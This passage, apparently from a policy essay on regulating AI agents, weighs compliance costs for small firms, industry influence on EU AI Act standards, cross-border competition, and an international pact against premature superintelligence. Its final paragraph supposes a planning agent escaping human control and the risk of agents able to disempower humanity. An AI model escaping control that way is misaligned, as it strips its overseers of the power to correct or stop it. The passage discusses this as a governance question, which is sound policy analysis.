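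Fixed compliance costs also weigh most on small firms. If a trained overseer and a yearly audit cost £50,000, that is 0.5% of sales for a shop that sells £10 million a year and 10% for one that sells £500,000. A rule meant to stop firms from competing to loosen limits on their agents could therefore leave the market to the largest firms. Exempting small firms avoids this, and the EU's AI Act lightens some duties for them, but exempt firms would still compete with firms the rule binds. It might be better to exempt agents with little reach instead of firms with few staff. A small shop's agent with a £20,000 weekly budget can't do much damage to strangers, while a five-person company could run an agent that trades millions of pounds.

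Large companies can also shape the rules. The European body that writes technical standards for the Act draws its members largely from industry, and critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access while the Code of Practice was being written. Such companies know the technology best, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. But a company that helps write a standard can steer it towards what it already does, which burdens its competitors and leaves the limits on its own agents unchanged.

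### Rivals in other countries

Mark Walker of the technology firm T4i told ITWeb that the race between countries, as well as companies, makes common safeguards hard to achieve. The difficulty depends on where the rivals compete. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based, and some systems whose output people use in the EU. An American developer that sells a hiring agent to a German manufacturer will therefore have the same duties as a French competitor.

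The manufacturer has less protection. It must pay someone to oversee its hiring agent, while a competitor in Brazil that hires only Brazilians does not have to, and the two may sell the same machines in Canada. The difference is probably too small to matter, because hiring is a minor part of the cost of a machine. It would matter more for a company that sells only work done by agents, such as writing software for foreign clients, because supervision could be a large share of its costs and the client could change supplier in a day.

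For the most dangerous agents, control over a market isn't enough. If a long-term planning agent escaped human control in one country, a ban on its sale elsewhere would not protect anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes a pact between governments. It argues that current training methods don't produce agents that people could trust with the power to disempower humanity. Governments would then face the same questions as Alder and Birch. If each government expected to suffer from a disaster wherever it started, the pact could resemble the assurance game, in which trust in the others is enough to secure cooperation. If some thought the danger remote and the advantage large, they would gain by cheating, and the pact would need inspections that other governments trusted.
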